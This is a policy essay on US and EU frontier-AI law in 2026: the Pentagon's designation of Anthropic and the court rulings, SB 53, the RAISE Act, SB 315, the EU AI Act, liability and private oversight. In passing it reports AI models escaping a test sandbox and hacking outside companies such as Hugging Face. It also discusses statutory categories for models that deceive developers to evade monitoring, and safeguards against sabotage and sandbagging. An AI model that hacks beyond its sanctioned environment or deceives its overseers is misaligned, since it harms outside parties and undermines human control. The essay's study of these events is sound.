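When the government doesn't publish its reasons for an order, it is hard to tell whether the order is a safety measure or a punishment. That question arose in June because the government had already acted against Anthropic over a different matter.

The Pentagon had been using Claude under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, it asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing among other things that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Bullock and colleagues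 had ranked that authority first in 2024.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, the day President Trump announced his ban on federal use of its technology, Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) reports that no American company had received such a designation before. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, and the courts disagreed.

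In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces the government's reasons to a four-page memorandum, in which a Pentagon official warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access or change a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government then argued instead that it did not trust the company, citing its hostility in the press. Yet the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the same official wrote to Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

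Lin concluded that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. She struck down the contractor ban, Trump's ban on federal use and one designation. The Pentagon could still buy AI from other suppliers.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2-1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to keep the model from performing military functions, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down during an operation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Anthropic's request for a rehearing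 by the full court was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

The disagreement is partly due to the different statutes. The one before Lin concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the one before the appeals court covers manipulation by any person. Katsas's concern is also more plausible for future models than for deployed ones, because Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and could avoid the risk entirely by not buying Claude. These facts, and the threat to compel Anthropic to supply the same product, make Lin's account of the motive more convincing.

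Unlike the other cases, the designation created legal pressure against safety conduct, because the government penalised a developer for restricting the use of its model. Anthropic kept both restrictions but says it lost billions of dollars in business, so other developers have seen what a similar refusal could cost them.

### Whether the June order was political

The history with the Pentagon makes the June order look suspicious. Commerce acted against Anthropic alone, over a weakness that rival models apparently shared. Two days later, Hegseth posted that every passing day proved the Pentagon had been right to remove the company. According to Wingrove and Metz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background during the talks with Commerce, which helped reduce friction. His level of involvement should not have mattered if the dispute was purely technical.

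There are good arguments on the other side. The warning came from Amazon, which sells competing models but had also invested about $8 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous to release widely. Semafor reports that Anthropic had dismissed the White House's concerns about Fable 5's safeguards, which might explain why it received an order while OpenAI received only a request. Commerce lifted the controls in 18 days, after Anthropic had dealt with the reported bypass, whereas the Pentagon was still defending its designation in September.

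The stated danger therefore plausibly explains why Commerce intervened, but not why it chose such a sweeping order on such short notice. There is much less evidence than in the Pentagon case, where Anthropic's lawsuit made the government's memorandum and emails public. Nobody has forced Commerce to produce equivalent records.

The two blacklistings strongly support Anthropic's warning to investors that it would keep facing more government scrutiny than its rivals. The FTC's inquiry supports it less, because it also covers OpenAI. Commerce can still reimpose the licence without publishing any criteria, so Anthropic has reason to avoid offending officials as well as to strengthen its safeguards.

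## Purpose-built AI laws, and whether existing law is enough without them

When the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026, no published rule specified how serious a flaw had to be to justify the order. Purpose-built AI laws set out developers' duties in advance. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for frontier developers, and the European Union has one that applies to American companies that sell there. Only the Californian and European laws were in force by early December.

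### What the statutes require

California's SB 53 covers any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA). When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

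General law imposes none of these duties. A company that says nothing about its testing is rarely guilty of deception, but SB 53 allows a large developer to be fined for that silence. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban applies no matter who heard the statement, whereas Florida and the other states suing OpenAI have to connect its statements about safety to consumers.

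But SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. A developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and may weaken them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The act does not forbid a developer from weakening or abandoning a promise to pause development near certain danger points. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all done so, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

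New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A 2026 amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million and each later one $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

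Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, becoming the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits and the duty to have a framework both start in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Incident reports go to the attorney general as well as the state's emergency agency (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026), so the official who can sue hears about incidents directly. Because the audits check compliance, a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

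The EU AI Act goes further than the American laws. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer must test such a model, including with adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code of practice that adds detail to the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

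| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
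| Outside checks | Developer must say how it uses them | Developer must say how it uses them | Annual independent audit | Commission can evaluate models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

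A $1 million penalty equals about 22 minutes of ChatGPT's revenue at its mid-2026 rate of $2 billion a month. Three per cent of a year's revenue at that rate would be $720 million. The American penalties are too small to deter a large developer, so these laws depend on publicity, companies' wish to obey the law, and what other laws add.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the break-ins

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face happened in SB 53's seventh month, and the company did not have to report it. The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

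- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour

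The definition of an incident is narrow. If a foreign government stole the weights of OpenAI's best model, the company would not have to report the theft as an incident until someone was hurt.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the last category could have applied. KQED reports that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have had to show that the models had used deceptive techniques against the company and that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California's position was that the hack fell below the reporting threshold. The incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards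 did not trigger the act either.

Legislators had considered a stronger law. Late amendments limited some types of incident to those that caused actual harm and lowered the highest penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, told KQED after the hack that he still considered it strong. By September, Pho reports, Wiener was saying that Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed SB 1047, the senator's earlier and broader bill, in 2024. That bill might have covered the Hugging Face incident, because it would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

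In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. By proposing this extension, it also admitted that the existing act missed a serious danger. The proposal was narrow but well aimed, since it described almost exactly what had happened at Hugging Face.

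The European code is better suited to such an event. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, and the code explicitly mentions cyberattacks. OpenAI could still have argued that the breach was not a "serious incident" under the AI Act, because the Act's definition focuses on death, damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. KQED reports that OpenAI contacted law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack. Reports to the Commission are normally confidential, so the public cannot tell whether the Commission was one of those authorities.

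### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known accusation under SB 53 came in the act's second month, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

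OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

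SB 53 excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its own framework. If a judge read OpenAI's framework as the Midas Project does, OpenAI could be liable even if it had misread the document in good faith. The judge could consider that good faith when setting the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

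The dispute also shows that the act gives developers an incentive to write vague commitments, because they can be fined for breaking a precise one but can argue about what a vague one means. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the act requires so little, essentially that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it.

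The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Ten months later there was no public sign of a lawsuit or penalty over the model.

### The enforcement record

No developer is known to have paid a penalty under SB 53. On September 30, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). The California Department of Justice also said it was investigating the Hugging Face attack and monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly. This scrutiny could lead to a case under SB 53, but no such case has been made public.

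Incident reports are equally hard to assess. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to start producing yearly summaries until January 1, 2027, and the public may not learn whether developers have filed any reports until the first summary appears. Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have told the office what happened even though OpenAI had no duty to. There is no public sign that Hugging Face did so.

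No one can have violated the New York and Illinois laws yet, because neither is in force. In Europe, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026 and does not appear to have used it. It has had that power for four months, which is very little time for a case in which the company has a right to see the evidence and reply.

General law has a much longer record, even over events that an AI statute would seem to cover. Alabama has no frontier AI law, but its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI within five weeks of the company's July disclosure. The attorney general's announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight". Ten states have sued OpenAI, including California, which has the only American frontier AI law in force. California's claims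 over OpenAI's testing are nonetheless for unfair competition and public nuisance.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to SB 53, which is less than a year old and covers a handful of companies, while general consumer law has existed for decades and covers almost every sale. None of the ten states has won a judgment, either. Still, SB 53 did not supply the main legal response to the most serious known incident, even though its title is the most directly relevant.

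### How the two kinds of law work together

SB 53's duties expressly add to those under existing law, and the act does not limit existing rights or remedies. Under deceptive-practices and securities law, regulators and investors can therefore compare the company's public framework with what the company does.

California's Unfair Competition Law offers a more direct connection, because it forbids any "unlawful" business practice and lets the attorney general base a claim on a breach of another statute. Suppose a developer's framework promises live monitoring of every dangerous hacking test, and the company turns the monitoring off to save time. Under SB 53, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for the violation. SB 53 does not expressly provide for an injunction when a developer violates its framework, but under the Unfair Competition Law a judge could order the company to turn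 the monitoring back on. The order would be specific and enforceable because the company wrote the standard itself.

Customers might also try to bring unfair competition claims based on violations of SB 53. Only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties, but California's highest court has sometimes let private plaintiffs base such claims on statutes they could not enforce directly. Customers would have to show that they had lost money or property because of the violation, and could win only refunds and an injunction. No court appears to have decided whether SB 53 can support these claims.

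A framework could also help someone injured by a model. In a negligence case, a jury asks what a reasonably careful company would have done. A company that described a precaution in its framework and then skipped it would struggle to argue that the precaution was impractical. Plaintiffs could also quote SB 53's opening findings, in which the legislature wrote that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Such a finding may influence a judge deciding whether developers owe a duty to strangers, though it creates no right to sue.

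Information gathered under one kind of law can help enforce the other. An incident report can lead to a case under general law, and an attorney general's subpoena can reveal that a developer broke its framework. If SB 53 had required OpenAI to report each loss of control that California's investigators later uncovered, the state could have known about the earlier ones before the attack on Hugging Face.

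All these combinations depend on a framework that contains definite commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) soon after the act passed. It objected that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project's allegation fits that prediction, because it came from outsiders comparing two public documents. They could not see the internal tests that would settle the dispute.

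### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government could also block state AI laws. In May 2025 congressional leaders considered a ten-year ban on enforcing them, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Later that year its supporters tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill, and 36 attorneys general from both parties objected. Congress passed the bill without it. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, also opened an inquiry into whether it could override state AI laws.

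In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as actively opposed to state regulation of frontier AI, but finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. California's SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when state officials proposed expanding it.

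SB 53 allows for a future federal standard. The Office of Emergency Services can let developers comply by following federal incident-reporting rules if those are at least as strict. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. OpenAI favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that later become a national standard.

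Overriding these statutes would make general law more important but, without a federal replacement, harder to enforce. The House version of the 2025 ban spared generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable technology, so states could still have sued developers for deception or negligence. But state law would no longer have required developers to publish a framework, and states would have lost the written commitments that make such suits easier to prove.

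### The case for relying on existing law

The Cato Institute (a libertarian think tank), the trade association NetChoice and the International Center for Law & Economics all argue that existing law already covers much of the harm that AI can do. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot, and a company that sells a dangerous product can be liable whatever technology the product uses. On this view, legislators should find a real gap in the law and fill only that gap. Otherwise they may write rules for last year's models and impose costs that large companies can bear more easily than smaller competitors.

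The record supports this argument more than advocates of new laws usually admit. General laws do not depend on a computing threshold or a list of incidents, so attorneys general could start investigating Hugging Face without waiting for a new statute. The penalties available to states are also much larger in total than any under California's SB 53. New Mexico's $942 million against Meta is 942 times the maximum penalty under that act.

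The clearest gap in existing law is disclosure. California requires a hacked company to reveal certain breaches of personal data, but KQED points out that no comparable law requires a developer to tell the public that its model did the hacking. Disclosure therefore depends on the victim noticing the hack or the developer choosing to report it, and two of Anthropic's victims had not noticed.

Criminal law has another gap. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion, people would call it espionage and probably a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. But the Act's central offences apply only to someone who intentionally accesses a computer. OpenAI told its models to hack a test environment, not Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would struggle to identify a person who intended the break-in.

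Cato and its allies could accept both points and propose two short amendments instead of a new regulatory system. That would be consistent with their principle, but would also concede that existing law is not enough by itself.

### Liability as the main instrument

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, regards liability as the core of good AI governance. A developer that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to find the cheapest effective precautions, and officials do not have to know in advance what those are. This matters because the developer usually understands its models better than any regulator does.

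Ordinary damages are inadequate for the largest risks because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than its assets. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases to account for the larger accidents the developer risked. If a developer's conduct has a probability *p* of causing a harm the developer can pay for, and a probability *q* of causing an uninsurable loss *L*, the punitive damages in the smaller case would be *q* × *L* ÷ *p*.

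Suppose a careless hacking test has a one in 100 chance of causing a break-in that costs a stranger $1 million, and a one in a million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million per test, but the expected cost of ordinary liability for the break-in is only $10,000, so the developer would ignore nearly all the danger. To correct this, a court would have to award $1 billion in punitive damages after a break-in.

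Current law makes such an award very unlikely. California allows punitive damages only with clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. The Supreme Court has held that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will satisfy the Constitution, which suggests a limit of just under $10 million in this example. Courts have sometimes considered the harm a defendant's conduct could have done to the plaintiff, but a catastrophe would mostly affect people outside the case. Judges and juries would also have to estimate *q*, and experts' estimates of it differ by factors of a thousand or more.

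Weil recognises that his approach may need legislation. He is therefore arguing more for a different purpose-built law than for relying on existing law. The new law would change the rules on damages and perhaps require developers to carry insurance.

Liability has a mixed record. The Raine family's suit probably helped bring forward OpenAI's parental controls, but there is no similar example for frontier testing. An ordinary damages award over the Hugging Face attack would be small, even though the attack revealed a much larger danger. Weil wants to change this, but no court has yet tried his solution on an AI developer.

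### Private oversight

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst and former White House adviser, thinks lawsuits are badly suited to frontier development because judges and juries decide slowly, after the event, and without much technical knowledge, and different courts can impose conflicting duties. In 2025 he proposed that governments license private bodies to set and check safety standards. A developer that chose to join one would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. It would lose that protection if the body withdrew its certification, and the government could revoke the licence of a body that was too lenient.

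The state cases against OpenAI support his criticism. Florida is still waiting for a ruling on its injunction, and ten courts may reach different conclusions. A specialist body could also have written a more workable rule on self-improving models than the one Arkansas requested.

The record of private oversight is less encouraging. OpenAI reportedly dictated the terms of METR's audit after the Hugging Face attack, whereas Anthropic later gave METR extensive access. Both companies chose how much to reveal, so the quality of each audit depended on the company's goodwill. A licensed body could make access a condition of certification, but developers could still look for a more lenient body. Ball's proposal relies on the government to notice and punish that.

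His proposal also depends on the lawsuits he criticises. A developer that expects to win in court, or to pay an amount it can easily afford, has little reason to accept strict supervision in exchange for protection from liability. The growing number of suits against OpenAI therefore makes private oversight more attractive to developers than it was in 2025.

California has begun to build part of such a system. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Neither has an enforcement record yet. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, also advised on *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing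 SB 53. So he objects to lawsuits as the main instrument, not to every AI statute.

### Acting before harm occurs

Supporters of new statutes argue that only purpose-built laws apply before anyone is hurt. The strongest reason to care about timing is that a large enough catastrophe could destroy the company or the courts, leaving victims with no way to get compensation.

The FTC, judges who grant injunctions, the attorneys general who supervise charities and the Commerce Department can all act under existing law before harm happens. But the FTC has to show likely injury, injunctions are slow, OpenAI is the only main developer that charity law covers, and Commerce acted without published criteria.

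SB 53's record does not show that a purpose-built law will do better than general-purpose law. The act was in force throughout the events that led to the Hugging Face attack, and it never made OpenAI tell the state about an incident. OpenAI may have broken its own framework by failing to monitor the tests. That would violate the act whether or not the attack was reportable, but the state has not publicly pursued this theory.

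The Carnegie report defends SB 53 differently, arguing that its main purpose is to generate evidence. Policymakers who regulate too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to reduce this dilemma by making companies explain their practices and letting officials verify what they write. The report treats the act as a first step and says California should make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. This is a more realistic aim than preventing every accident. But SB 53 fell short of that aim in an important case in its first year, because the best evidence about models escaping control came from a victim, voluntary disclosures and an investigation under general powers.

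Its failure is not a good argument against purpose-built laws in general, because the fault lay in the definition of an incident, which a single amendment could correct. The legislature removed or narrowed the provisions that might have covered the break-ins, partly to overcome opposition from industry. Faster reporting would not correct the fault. New York's final law sets a 72-hour deadline, but it aligns key definitions with California's, and the deadline will make little difference to an event that developers do not have to report.

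California may soon try a stronger version. On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, published on November 18, recommends that the state rather than the companies set baseline standards, and that independent testers check models throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends expanding incident reporting, letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and allowing limits on AI that designs its own successors.

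Independent checks during training would fill the largest gap in both bodies of law, because the 2026 break-ins happened before OpenAI and Anthropic had any release for a regulator to review. The shutdown power is riskier. Commerce issued its order to Anthropic quickly partly because it didn't give the company a hearing, and a state that acted as quickly could make the same mistakes. A useful version of the power would define an emergency, require officials to publish their reasons soon afterwards, and let a judge review the order within days.

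In early December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). If it passes, Bonta would no longer have to rely on a century-old nuisance doctrine or an unfair business practices law to argue that a company should develop its models more slowly.
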